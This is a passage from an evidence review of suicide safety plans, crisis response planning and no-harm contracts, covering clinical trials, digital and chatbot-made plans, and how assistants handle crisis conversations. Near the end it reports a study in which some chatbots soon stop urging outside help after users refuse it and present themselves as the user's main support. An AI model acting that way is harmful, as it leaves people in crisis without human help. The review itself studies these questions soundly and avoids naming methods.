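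Delay may also help. If the urge usually peaks and then fades, an hour in a café could get Maya past the worst of it, even if nothing in her life has changed. This is hard to test directly because researchers would have to observe people during a crisis.

Some of the benefit may come from the session itself. *Effect of crisis response planning on patient mood and clinician decision making* (Bryan, Mintz and colleagues, 2018) compared soldiers' moods just before and after they made a CRP or answered a question about their safety. Negative feelings fell more in both CRP groups than in the group asked the question, before the soldiers could have used the card in a later crisis. Positive feelings rose more among those who discussed their reasons for living. These soldiers were also less likely to enter a psychiatric hospital, although clinicians rated the risk about the same in every group.

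The steps that involve other people may work by ending a person's isolation or getting them into treatment sooner. Bryan and colleagues point to indirect evidence from dialectical behaviour therapy, a longer treatment for people who repeatedly harm themselves. When researchers tested its components separately, training in skills such as noticing warning signs, coping alone and using social support accounted for more of the benefit than individual therapy did. Patients practise these skills far more over months of training than in a single session with a card.

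Means safety has the strongest evidence of any step, though most of that evidence comes from outside safety planning. In *The Airman's Edge Project*, Baker, Bryan and colleagues (2021) borrow an idea from workplace safety, where removing a hazard protects people more reliably than giving them protective equipment they must remember to use. They cite an Israeli military policy that restricted soldiers' access to one means at weekends, after which suicides in the force fell by 40%. Unlike a policy that binds everyone, a safety plan depends on Maya agreeing and on Jo doing what she said she would. The soldiers in the 2017 trial also appeared to benefit from a CRP without this step, so means safety is unlikely to be the only thing that works.

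### The direct comparison with a contract

Bryan and colleagues ran the one randomised trial that compares a plan directly with a contract for safety. They recruited 97 active-duty soldiers who came for an emergency mental health appointment at Fort Carson, Colorado, and had either thought about suicide in the past week or ever attempted it. A computer assigned 32 to a contract, 32 to the standard CRP and 33 to the enhanced CRP. The same four social workers delivered all three. Soldiers in every group also received a risk assessment, supportive listening, a list of crisis numbers and a referral for treatment.

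The contract was a single spoken question about whether the soldier would be able to stay safe if sent home that day. The answer is more a prediction than a promise, and the question is much less detailed than the negotiated agreements some clinicians used. The trial compares a plan with the sort of quick safety check that was routine at the base, so it cannot show how a plan would do against a carefully negotiated contract. The soldiers with plans also received additional help with coping and support, so the trial does not isolate any harm from asking the question.

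Over six months, 5 of the 32 soldiers in the contract group attempted suicide, compared with 3 of the 65 who had made a CRP. One of those three died. About a quarter of the soldiers dropped out of the follow-up. After adjusting for this, Bryan and colleagues estimated attempt rates of 19% in the contract group and 5% in the CRP group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of attempts in the two groups over time, was 0.24, the source of the often-quoted 76% reduction. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with anything from a 94% reduction to a 4% reduction.

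Even that result is fragile. When Bryan and colleagues adjusted for the severity of the soldiers' suicidal thoughts at the start, the hazard ratio was 0.29 and the interval ran from 0.06 to 1.18, a range that includes no effect. A simple comparison of the raw counts (3 of 65 against 5 of 32, by Fisher's exact test) gives a probability of about 0.11 that chance alone would produce a gap at least as unusual. This test is cruder than the published analysis because it ignores the timing of attempts and the dropouts, but it shows how much the result depends on one or two people.

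Bryan and colleagues had planned to enroll 360 soldiers in the trial, but a review board suspended recruitment for a year after staff changes. They calculated that 96 would still be enough to detect a halving of attempts in the main comparison. That looks optimistic, because at the 19% attempt rate later seen in the contract group, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a halving. When a trial is this small, only a very large difference can reach statistical significance, so significant results tend to exaggerate the benefit. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that a plan works better than a brief safety question, but it is a poor guide to how much better.

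Suicidal thoughts became less severe in all three groups. Over six months, the average score on a scale from 0 to 38 fell from 17.0 to 6.7 in the contract group, from 14.7 to 2.9 with the standard plan and from 13.9 to 2.0 with the enhanced plan. Scores fell faster overall with a plan, but not steadily, and at three months the standard-plan group had a slightly worse average than the contract group. Soldiers with plans spent fewer days in hospital than those with contracts and had about as many outpatient sessions.

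There were two suicide attempts with the enhanced card and one with the standard card, far too few to show whether discussing reasons for living helps. Jobes and Chalker call the trial convincing, which is too strong. PHCoE's *Crisis Response Planning for Suicidality* (2021), an evidence brief for the US military health system, is more careful. It notes that the official 2019 recommendation for CRPs rested on this one trial, that the guideline expressed low confidence in the evidence, and that the study should be repeated.

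### Plans with follow-up calls

The largest study of the SPI itself is *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018). It followed 1,640 patients who had gone to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour and did not need admission. Staff at five hospitals offered the SPI with follow-up calls, and four other hospitals gave their usual care. Bryan and colleagues, describing early data from the VA work, report that patients received weekly calls until they started outpatient treatment, with an average of 3.7 calls each.

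In the six months after the visit, 36 of the 1,186 patients at the intervention hospitals (3.03%) had a record of suicidal behaviour, compared with 24 of the 454 at the comparison hospitals (5.29%). The odds ratio was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.95). *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* presents this as a reduction of almost half, which is accurate in relative terms. The absolute difference is about 2.25 percentage points. If the intervention caused all of that difference, clinicians would need to give the plan and calls to about 44 patients to prevent one from having a recorded episode within six months. A rough confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 4.5 points, so the number of patients needed could be as low as 22 or far higher than 44.

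Nobody assigned the hospitals at random, so the two groups may have differed in their patients, their local services or how carefully staff recorded suicidal behaviour. A clinician who rings every week is also more likely to hear about an attempt, which could have hidden some of the benefit. With only nine hospitals, one or two unusual ones could shift the result, however many patients each saw.

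This study compared the SPI with usual care, which may have included no-harm contracts for some patients but was not defined by them. It therefore did not test whether the SPI is superior to such contracts, although Jobes and Chalker write that it demonstrated this. The VA has kept the plan and the calls together and has been extending the programme across its 140 health care systems, with calls continuing until the veteran is in treatment.

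ED-SAFE also combined a plan with telephone calls. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) describes 1,376 adults who went to eight American emergency departments within a week of a suicide attempt or active suicidal thoughts. At each hospital, staff first gave usual care, then began screening every patient for suicide risk, and finally added the intervention. This consisted of a further risk assessment by the doctor, a safety plan that a nurse gave the patient to fill in alone, and up to seven calls over the following year. A partner or relative could receive up to four more.

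Within a year, 22.9% of patients in the usual-care phase had attempted suicide, compared with 21.5% in the screening phase and 18.3% in the intervention phase. Screening alone made almost no difference. The intervention rate was 4.6 points lower than the usual-care rate, or one patient in 22, and total attempts fell from 224 among 497 patients to 157 among 502. The difference in time to a first attempt was not statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.08), but it was clearer after Miller and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients (hazard ratio 0.73, confidence interval 0.55 to 0.97). Because the phases took place at different times, something else could also have changed between them, although they found no sign of a trend within each phase.

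The plan probably accounts for little of this. Of the 305 patients who completed a first call, only 114 (37%) said they had received a written plan. If 37% of all patients in the intervention phase had one, and the plan alone caused the 4.6-point fall, attempts among patients with plans would have had to fall by about 12 points, which is more than half. Some patients may have forgotten receiving a plan, but a forgotten plan would not have helped them much. The calls are a more likely explanation. Patients who took any calls completed a median of six, and those who never picked up still received voicemails and personal letters.

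ED-SAFE 2, led by Edwin Boudreaux, put more effort into the safety plan. The regular staff of eight emergency departments delivered the care and were coached on finding and fixing gaps in it, according to NIMH's *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk*. They were to screen more patients and write plans with them. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, describes these as six-step plans that clinicians and patients make together.

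The main analysis covered 2,761 visits by patients whom the hospitals had sent home. It counted patients who, within six months, died by suicide, returned to an emergency department or entered hospital because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. One of these outcomes followed 21% of visits in the baseline year, 22% in the year when staff introduced the changes and 15.3% in the year after. The adjusted odds were 43% lower in the final year than at baseline. The unadjusted risk fell by about 27%, or one fewer patient with such an outcome for every 18 sent home.

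The outcome did not improve at all in the middle year, when joint planning began, which makes it harder to credit the planning for the later improvement. Staff may have needed a year to get good at joint planning, which would be a reason to measure the quality of plans. But the hospitals were also changing their screening and other routines, and the number of discharged patients in the sample dropped from 1,030 to 764, so the mix of patients sent home may have changed by the end.

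The outcome is also hard to interpret because only nine of the 546 patients who had it died, and nearly all the rest had returned for care. Maya's plan lists the emergency department, so if she followed it and went there, ED-SAFE 2 would have counted her visit as a bad outcome. Fewer visits could mean fewer crises or fewer people asking for help.

### Pooling the studies

The claim that safety plans work usually rests on a 2021 meta-analysis by Nuij and colleagues, which combined six studies with 3,536 adults. Patients who received an intervention based on a safety plan had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour than patients in the comparison groups (relative risk 0.57, confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). This means that suicidal behaviour was prevented in about one of every 16 patients who received the intervention, compared with one in 44 in Stanley's study. The figures differ mainly because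 suicidal behaviour was more common in the pooled studies, so the same relative reduction prevents more of it.

The meta-analysis shares the weaknesses of the studies it pooled. Stanley's study and ED-SAFE supplied about three quarters of the participants and of the people with suicidal behaviour, and neither study randomised individual patients. Nuij and colleagues judged four of the six studies to be at high risk of bias and saw signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The interventions also varied widely. One was a three-session therapy, and two took place within case management services in Taiwan.

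In a letter to the journal, *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (2022), the psychiatrist Allan House called the meta-analysis's conclusion "too sanguine". He thought common sense made safety planning tempting to support, but that it might not be powerful enough to change how people respond to distress. The only firm conclusion, in his view, was that better studies were needed. In their *Authors' reply*, Nuij and colleagues accepted that the issues were important but held that they did not change the overall conclusions. House is right about the size of the effect, since the 43% figure looks precise but summarises studies that probably overstate the benefit. But most of the studies found effects in the same direction, and safety planning is better supported than a no-harm promise.

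The evidence for young people is much more limited. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found ten studies with about a thousand participants, nearly all of them teenagers, and could pool only five. Safety planning was not associated with a reduction in suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour, suicide attempts or return visits to hospital. This does not rule out a benefit, because the pooled studies were small (36 to 250 participants each) and several comparison groups also received active care. Most of the interventions combined the plan with family sessions or motivational interviewing, so even a clear benefit would have been hard to attribute to the plan itself. Clinicians routinely use safety plans with adolescents, but the claim that these plans are evidence-based rests mostly on studies of adults.

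*Longitudinal trajectories of non-suicidal self-injury, suicidal ideation, and suicide attempts*, a November 2026 study of adolescent outpatients, found that how parents perceived the safety plan was linked to a fall in self-injury without suicidal intent, but not to any change in suicidal thoughts. The plan itself may not have caused the fall, because parents who value a plan may also watch their children more closely, and parents whose child is improving may think better of the plan.

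Safety plans may also help some adults more than others. *Safety Planning for Suicidal Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2024) reported research suggesting that planning may help more when a patient comes to an emergency department with a new mental health crisis. The researchers thought it might give these patients a clear idea of what to do if the crisis came back. People with a long history of crises may already have worked out much of what a plan contains, or may have tried it and found that it didn't help enough.

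### Thoughts and deaths

Safety plans may reduce suicide attempts without much reducing suicidal thoughts. Only three studies in Nuij's meta-analysis measured suicidal thoughts. Their results varied widely, and the pooled effect was fairly large but not statistically significant. Bryan's group has since reported a rapid fall in suicidal thoughts among veterans who made a CRP during intensive treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (covered by HCPLive, 2024). A weak effect on thoughts would not be surprising, since a plan like Maya's does not pay off her debts. Her plan would still be working if she kept having suicidal thoughts but got through them safely.

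Nobody has shown that a safety plan prevents deaths. Two people died by suicide in the usual-care phase of ED-SAFE and three in the intervention phase, too few to show whether the intervention made a difference. At the study's overall rate of five deaths among 1,376 patients over a year, a trial would need nearly 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deaths. Researchers count attempts instead because they are common enough to study, but an intervention could prevent many attempts without preventing the same share of deaths.

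*Strategies to prevent death by suicide* (2017) pooled randomised trials of many interventions and found only one that significantly reduced suicide deaths. This was the World Health Organization's "brief intervention and contact", which relies on staff staying in touch with people after they leave hospital. In three trials with 2,028 people, the odds of suicide were 80% lower in the groups that received it.

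### The plan, its quality and the calls

An AI assistant can help someone write a safety plan but usually cannot call them the next day, so it matters whether the plan or the calls helped patients. In most of these studies, patients received both. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a narrative review from July 2026, concluded that safety planning appeared to work better when combined with calls, referrals or other contact than alone.

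Separate evidence supports contact without a safety plan. Jobes and Chalker describe a trial by Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom in which patients who had refused further treatment after leaving a psychiatric hospital received short, caring letters for five years. They died by suicide less often than similar patients who received no letters. Later trials of postcards, emails and text messages have had mixed results. If letters alone can help, some of the benefit in Stanley's study and ED-SAFE probably came from patients knowing that someone would contact them.

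Bryan's trial, in which soldiers made their CRP in a single session, is again the best evidence for a plan without calls. An interviewer still phoned all the soldiers after one, three and six months, though, to ask how they were. Every group got the same calls, so the calls cannot explain the difference between the groups, but they may have made all the soldiers a little safer.

Safety plans vary in quality. A form that a patient fills in alone in a busy emergency department may contain "ring a friend" and little else, while a clinician who has heard the patient's story would press for a name, a phone number and a second person to try. Bryan and colleagues recorded every session and checked that it contained the right parts. Hardly anyone does this outside a trial, and *Suicide Safety Planning*, a survey of clinicians, noted how little was known about how they use the plans in practice. Four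 of the ten studies in Albaum's review did not report what their plans contained. When a study finds no benefit, it is therefore often unclear whether good plans failed or patients never had them.

To separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a plan, calls, both or neither, and check the quality of the plans. None of these studies did that. One study in Albaum's review gave every adolescent a plan and varied the number of follow-up calls from one to six. That design can show whether extra calls help people who already have a plan, but not whether a plan helps without calls.

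## Safety plans made with software or alone

When an AI assistant helps someone write a safety plan, no clinician takes part, and usually nobody calls the next day to check on the person. The evidence on such plans comes mostly from studies of apps, tablets and forms that people complete by themselves, and most of those studies still involved a clinician in some way.

In many studies of "digital safety plans", patients kept a plan from a clinic on a phone. Melvin (2019), in *Evaluating the Feasibility and Effectiveness of an Australian Safety Planning Smartphone Application*, asked people in treatment for suicide risk to keep their plans in an app called BeyondNow for two months. Their suicidal thoughts became less severe and they coped better, but the study had no comparison group, so treatment alone might explain the improvement. In *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent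 Emergency Departments Visits*, psychiatrists set up the plan in the app with the patient. *MYPLAN*, a Danish trial, compared an app with a paper plan. The researchers enrolled 365 of a planned 546 patients, and only half answered the questionnaire at twelve months. The conference abstract gives no results because the researchers had not yet unmasked the two groups when they wrote it. Both groups were in clinical care, so the trial can show whether a plan works better in an app than on paper, but not how well either works without a clinician.

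A phone at least keeps the plan within reach. In *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults*, participants with an app opened their plans about 15 times on average. Those who opened them more often tended to have larger falls in suicidal thoughts over two months (a correlation of −0.47 among 26 people). As with Bryan's cards, this may be because people who are recovering find a plan easier to use.

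### When nobody helps with the answers

The best comparison of plans made with and without a clinician comes from an emergency department in the north-eastern United States. Larkin (2023), in *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality*, randomly assigned 47 patients at risk of suicide to make a six-step plan in one of three ways, as part of a programme called ReachCare. One group used a chatbot on a tablet, which played a short video and then gave prompts and questions that patients answered by typing. The other two groups worked with a clinician, one in person and one by video.

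| How the patient made the plan | Patients | Median time | Median quality (0 to 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a tablet | 16 | 15 minutes | 30 |
| Clinician in person | 15 | 38 minutes | 30 |
| Clinician by video | 16 | 42.5 minutes | 28 |

A rater who did not know which group each plan came from scored its quality by checking whether every line was filled in and whether the entries were specific. By that measure, the chatbot produced equally good plans in less than half the time. Patients liked all three versions about equally. Plans made with a clinician tended to list more professionals, and plans made on the tablet tended to list more ways of coping alone, but either difference could be due to chance.

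With about 15 patients in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference in plan quality. A good score shows only that a plan was complete and specific, and Larkin did not report whether patients later used their plans or harmed themselves. Nobody helped the patients with the tablet answer the questions, but they were in a supervised setting. Across the trial, 41 of the 47 patients were in the hospital on an involuntary hold, 45 were under observation, and most went on to a psychiatric ward. A user who writes a plan with an assistant alone at home has none of that supervision. Researchers also did not approach patients who were too ill or agitated. The app's developers were among the paper's authors.

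*Perceived Usefulness of Self-Guided Versus Collaborative Suicide Safety Plans in Online Help-Seekers* (2024) reports an online survey of 131 people with safety plans. Those who had made the plan with someone else, usually a health professional, had more severe suicidal thoughts and found their plans less useful than those who had written their own. This does not show that working alone is better, because people with more severe thoughts are more likely to be seeing a professional already, and a survey taken at a single point in time cannot separate the effect of the help from the reasons people needed it. The same confounding made no-harm contracts look dangerous in Drew's hospital records.

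In *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth*, Gorka, Fuller and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 51 adolescents aged 14 to 18 with recent suicidal thoughts to make a crisis response plan by chat, make one in person, or write a safety plan online without guidance. Two weeks later, about 40% reported no suicidal thoughts in the past week, with no difference between the groups. Scores on a scale of suicidal thoughts fell in the chat and self-guided groups but not in the in-person group. The abstract does not state whether a clinician or a program conducted the chat, so the result is not evidence that software can guide someone through making a plan. It does suggest that some teenagers are comfortable making a plan in writing. The trial cannot show that any of the three versions worked, because each group had only about 17 people and there was no comparison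 group without a plan.

A clinician may help most before the person starts filling in a safety plan form. Lohani, Bryan and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration matters*, randomly assigned 82 adults to one of two assessments and one of two plans. In the assessment, a clinician either asked a structured set of questions or invited the person to tell the story of a recent crisis. The person then either filled in a safety plan form alone or worked out a crisis response plan (CRP) with the clinician. For two weeks before and two weeks after, participants answered questions about suicidal thoughts on their phones three times a day.

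Suicidal thoughts eased in all four groups, and eased more in the two groups that had told their story. In those two groups, they fell by 0.26 standard deviations among people who then filled in the form alone and by 0.19 among those who worked on the plan with the clinician. These effects are small and come from the 66 people who finished the study. Even those who filled in the form alone had a clinician explain it beforehand and review it afterwards. An assistant could also ask what happened before the last crisis and what helped, and use the answers to fill in the plan, but it is unknown whether telling the story to software has the same effect.

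### Programmes that people follow alone

A well-written plan may not prevent suicide attempts, so studies that counted attempts matter more. One such trial, reported by Bryan, Simon and colleagues (2025) in *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk*, recruited 339 patients from six American psychiatric units. About half received OTX-202, an app that uses a chatbot and videos to teach twelve short lessons from cognitive behavioural therapy for suicide prevention. The first lesson covers crisis response planning and means safety. The other patients received a similar-looking control app with safety planning, referrals and information about mental health, but no training in managing emotions or questioning distressing thoughts.

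Among the 266 patients with follow-up data, 20 of 127 (15.7%) in the OTX-202 group attempted suicide, compared with 11 of 139 (7.9%) in the control group. The hazard ratio was 2.01 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 4.19), so the difference could be due to chance. But the trial's monitoring board recommended ending enrolment early because the trial was very unlikely to show a benefit.

HealthDay (2025) nevertheless reported that OTX-202 had reduced suicide attempts by 58%. That figure comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned, which covered only patients who had attempted suicide before the trial and counted abandoned and interrupted attempts as well as actual ones. For actual attempts alone, the adjusted rates in this subgroup were almost identical, at 0.33 per person per year with OTX-202 and 0.30 with the control app. The paper also reports that 20 people in the OTX-202 group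 made at least one actual attempt, but its table lists only 17 actual attempts in that group. Oui Therapeutics, which developed the app, funded the trial.

Bryan and colleagues suggest that the control app, a simpler safety planning app, may have helped patients, which would have made OTX-202 look worse by comparison. But every patient also received safety planning as part of ordinary hospital care, so the trial cannot show what the control app added. Many patients also stopped early, and patients completed an average of 4.4 sessions of OTX-202 or 5.9 of the control app. *OTX-202 Smartphone App to Reduce Suicidal Ideation Among High-Risk Transition-Age Youth*, a later study of 59 young outpatients, found that suicidal thoughts fell substantially over twelve weeks, but it had no control group.

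Two trials of other self-guided material are reasons for caution. O'Connor and colleagues (2017), in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, studied 518 people admitted to a Scottish hospital after a suicide attempt. Half received a sheet for pairing situations that might make them want to harm themselves with things they could do instead, in the form "if this happens, then I will do that". These pairings resemble the implementation intentions that may help explain why safety plans work. Over the next six months, people who received the sheet were about as likely to return to hospital after self-harm as people who received only usual care. The sheet was narrower than a safety plan, but the result shows that writing down if-then links does not reliably prevent such returns.

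In the other, more troubling trial, Gregory Simon and colleagues (2022, *JAMA*) randomly assigned 18,882 American outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care, an offer of care management or an offer of online training in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy. Over 18 months, self-harm was more common among those offered the training than among those who received usual care (hazard ratio 1.29, 97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64). Fewer than half of the patients took up the offer. Nobody knows why the rate was higher, and chance remains possible because the interval only just excludes no effect. The programme also taught ways of managing emotions and was not a safety plan. But the trial was far larger than any study of a self-guided plan, and given its result, we cannot assume that a brief online exercise is harmless.

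Larkin cites a 2020 meta-analysis that found a small but significant benefit from self-guided digital programmes for suicidality. Together, these studies suggest that results depend on what the programme contains and who receives it. A safety plan made with an assistant therefore needs its own trial, with suicide attempts among the outcomes.

### Koko and the use of crisis services

A conversation with software can also help by getting the user to contact a person. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested this in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019) with 1,580 users of Koko, a mental health service that reaches people through social networks and messaging apps. A classifier, sometimes with human moderators, had flagged these users' posts as a likely crisis. All the users saw a list of crisis services. The software then asked those in the treatment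 group how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely".

The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not getting in touch. They could choose more than one, and each led to a short reply. More than half (53.1%) chose "I just want to chat", 42.5% did not want anyone to call the police, and 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense. Someone worried about the police could read that fewer than 1% of calls to lifelines lead to an emergency visit.

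Koko sent a follow-up question several hours later. Of the people who answered, 48.9% in the treatment group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% in the control group. If the difference is real, one extra person used a service for every 11 who received the treatment. But only 41.3% of participants answered. If everyone who did not answer had used no service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person in 23. The outcome was also self-reported, one of the authors co-founded Koko, and the trial did not measure later self-harm. Even so, the trial is rare experimental evidence that software can make a referral more effective, in this case by asking people what was keeping them from using a crisis service.

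Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, later tested a one-minute online exercise. Koko's software detected crisis-related language on partner platforms such as Tumblr and directed those users to Koko. Users who appeared to be at risk received either a crisis hotline number or the exercise. Good Good Good's *Meet the Nonprofit Helping Teens Find Mental Health Help On Social Media* describes a 2022 Stony Brook University study, apparently the same one, in which young people who used Koko felt less hopeless than those who received a more traditional response. Feeling less hopeless soon after an exercise is welcome, but it does not show that people got through the crisis more safely. Koko disclosed in its privacy policy and terms of service that it might use people's data for research, which is weak consent for an experiment on people in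 crisis.

### Language models that grade plans

No published trial appears to have followed people who wrote a safety plan with a general-purpose assistant to see whether they later attempted suicide. Some researchers have instead used software to help clinicians, as in *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, a pilot study of a program that lets professionals practise safety planning.

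*Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings* (Donnelly, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could judge how specific a safety plan was. The researchers compared scores from three models (GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and o3-mini) with scores from trained human raters on 266 plans from 61 clinics in New York State. The models scored the steps on warning signs, ways of coping alone, making the surroundings safer and reasons for living. The researchers left out the steps that name other people because removing private information had left too many gaps.

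On the original four-point scale, the models' ratings often differed from the human raters'. The best F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, was 52 for warning signs and 61 for making the surroundings safer. Merging two of the four levels raised the best scores to 79 and 77. The models could then be accurate enough to flag vague entries for a clinician, but about a quarter of their judgements would still need correcting. All three models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

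The human scores also show how specific safety plans are in ordinary clinical practice. Of 770 entries on ways to cope alone, the raters judged 45% to be general. Of 405 entries on making the surroundings safer, they judged that 29% contained nothing usable and another 37% were general, and they gave only 10% the top score. An assistant that kept asking "which friend?" or "what would you do first?" might therefore write a more specific plan than many patients get from a clinic. But a specific plan is useful only if the person can carry it out, and an assistant knows much less than a clinician about whether the named friend is reliable.

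### What assistants do when the user refuses help

Current assistants almost always recommend human help when someone first mentions suicide, but they differ in how they respond when the person refuses. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused each referral, up to ten times, with lines such as "I'd rather keep talking to you". The user changed the subject to medieval history once the chatbot stopped recommending outside help or had recommended it after all ten refusals.

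Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 then stopped recommending it almost immediately, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. The table shows, for six of the chatbots, the share of replies to a refusal that contained each kind of content.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Advised means safety | Asked about the user's safety | Asked what stood in the way of help |
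|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 96.7% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 1.6% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 66.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 1.6% | 83.5% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 28.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Persistence in recommending help is a poor measure of quality on its own. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time but rarely urged the user to turn to anyone else, although it returned to the referral after the change of subject in 76% of conversations. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five product lines with two versions, the newer version stopped sooner than the older one, though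 in both Claude lines the older version's persistence was already low, leaving little room for a decline.

The severity of the disclosure made less difference than the choice of chatbot. On average, the chatbots kept recommending outside help through only 1.26 more refusals when the user had stated an intention to act than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. After the change of subject, they raised outside help again in 68% of conversations where the user had stated an intention to act, compared with 40% where the user had expressed a passive wish.

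The chatbots rarely did what had helped in the Koko trial. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2%) asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. That question is central to gatekeeper training, which teaches members of the public to help suicidal people find care. Most of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested offered to keep talking, unlike OLMo in Judd and colleagues' *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), so the problem now is more often how chatbots handle the rest of the conversation.

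The percentages are only a rough guide to how the products behave. The simulated user was more rigid than a real one, and the tests ran without the extra instructions that companies give their consumer apps. A language model coded the content of the replies, and the researchers checked its coding against one person's for 100 replies.

These tests measure very little of safety planning. Nepal and colleagues analysed advice on means safety, which is one step of a plan. They also coded suggestions such as going somewhere safer or putting off any action until morning, but did not analyse them. Their script would have cut a full plan short, because a plan that listed a crisis line counted as a referral and triggered another refusal. *VERA-MH* (2026), which uses simulated conversations and a rubric developed by clinicians, is meant to measure a chatbot's safety, not how well it helps. Nepal and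 colleagues describe it as scoring whether the chatbot recognises risk and directs the user to help, and a chatbot could do both without starting a plan. Anthropic's published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 give only the share of appropriate responses, not how often the model wrote a plan.

None of these measures records whether an assistant asks for a no-harm promise, or whether it stops asking about the user's safety that night once the user has made one. A company could therefore improve every score without learning whether its assistant handles promises well.

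### Means safety without naming means

When Anthropic's classifier flags a conversation with Claude, a banner links to a five-minute safety plan from Koko, alongside the crisis services described earlier. The plan's steps are fixed, so the user does not depend on the model to include them all. Some entries may be thin, because five minutes is short compared with 15 for the chatbot in ReachCare and 20 to 60 for a CRP with a clinician. Koko's two trials tested the replies to common barriers and the one-minute exercise, so they are not evidence for this plan.

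The user may also want to work on a plan in the conversation itself, and means safety is then the most delicate step. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions that Claude receives in the company's own apps. They tell Claude not to name, list or describe methods when it discusses this step with someone at risk, even to explain what to remove, because the mention could itself be a trigger. (They also limit what Claude may claim about the confidentiality of helplines.)

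The assistant can still suggest practical steps. Suppose Sam, a fictional user, writes that he thinks about ending his life most evenings but won't act tonight. The assistant asks, "Is there anything near you that you've thought of using to hurt yourself? You don't need to tell me what it is." Sam replies that there is, in his bedroom. "Then let's put some distance between you and it while things are this hard," the assistant writes. "Is there someone who could look after it?" Sam says his brother is downstairs, but he doesn't want a big conversation. The assistant suggests, "You could tell him you're having a rough time and ask him to take it out of your room and keep it somewhere you can't get to. It's better if he moves it, so you don't have to handle it. Could you ask him now, and wait downstairs while he moves it?"

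The assistant can do all of this by calling the object "it", and can keep doing so and ask the same questions if Sam names the object. If his brother were away, Sam could go somewhere else for the evening, or a crisis counsellor could help him work out who to ask. If Sam wrote that he might act now, the assistant should set aside the rest of the plan, direct him to emergency help or a crisis line, and encourage him to be with his brother.

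A clinician can ask exactly what the danger is and give precise advice about storage, while an assistant that avoids naming methods may miss a second danger that Sam hasn't thought to mention. There seems to be no study of whether naming methods in this setting does harm. But the assistant cannot see how Sam reacts, and a list of things to remove could suggest a method he had not considered, so general wording is the better default. The clinician or counsellor who goes over the plan with him can give more detailed advice. The assistant also cannot check that the brother did anything, so it should not treat Sam's "done" as proof that the danger has passed.

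### Guiding a plan or only referring

Researchers disagree about whether an assistant should attempt safety planning. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) uses an instruction, based on clinical guidelines, that a reply to someone in crisis must be "a brief safety bridge to real human help, not counselling". The reply must express concern, give the 988 number and encourage the person to contact someone they trust who can be with them. A model that followed this instruction exactly could still fail the standard in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), which lists it as an error when a model identifies suicide risk but offers no structured plan beyond a crisis line.

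The case for only referring is strongest when someone may act soon. That person needs someone who can come to them or send help, and they could spend fifteen minutes typing a plan while nobody else knows about the danger. Referral also avoids relying on an untested intervention, which is a serious concern given Gregory Simon's result. A finished plan might also reassure people as a promise does. The user could decide that they no longer need to call, and a parent who found the plan could think that someone was already dealing with the problem.

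But a referral helps only people who take it up, and most of the Koko users who were asked did not expect to. Under a strict referral policy, someone who says no can receive only the same advice again, as the users of Gemini 3.7 Flash did. A safety plan gives the assistant something else to offer. A person can do the first steps alone, so someone who refuses to talk to anyone can still write down their warning signs and what helped last time. In later steps, they name people they could be with and people they could tell, which brings the conversation back to other people without repeating the advice they turned down.

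The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because a good plan includes a referral. An assistant can first give the crisis line in one sentence, then ask directly whether the person might act tonight. If they might, involving another person should come before finishing the plan, though anything they might use to harm themselves can be moved out of reach at the same time. If they are not about to act, or have refused help, the assistant can ask what stands in the way of getting help and offer to start a plan. The assistant should keep the crisis number in the conversation either way, since nobody can reliably judge the danger from a chat.

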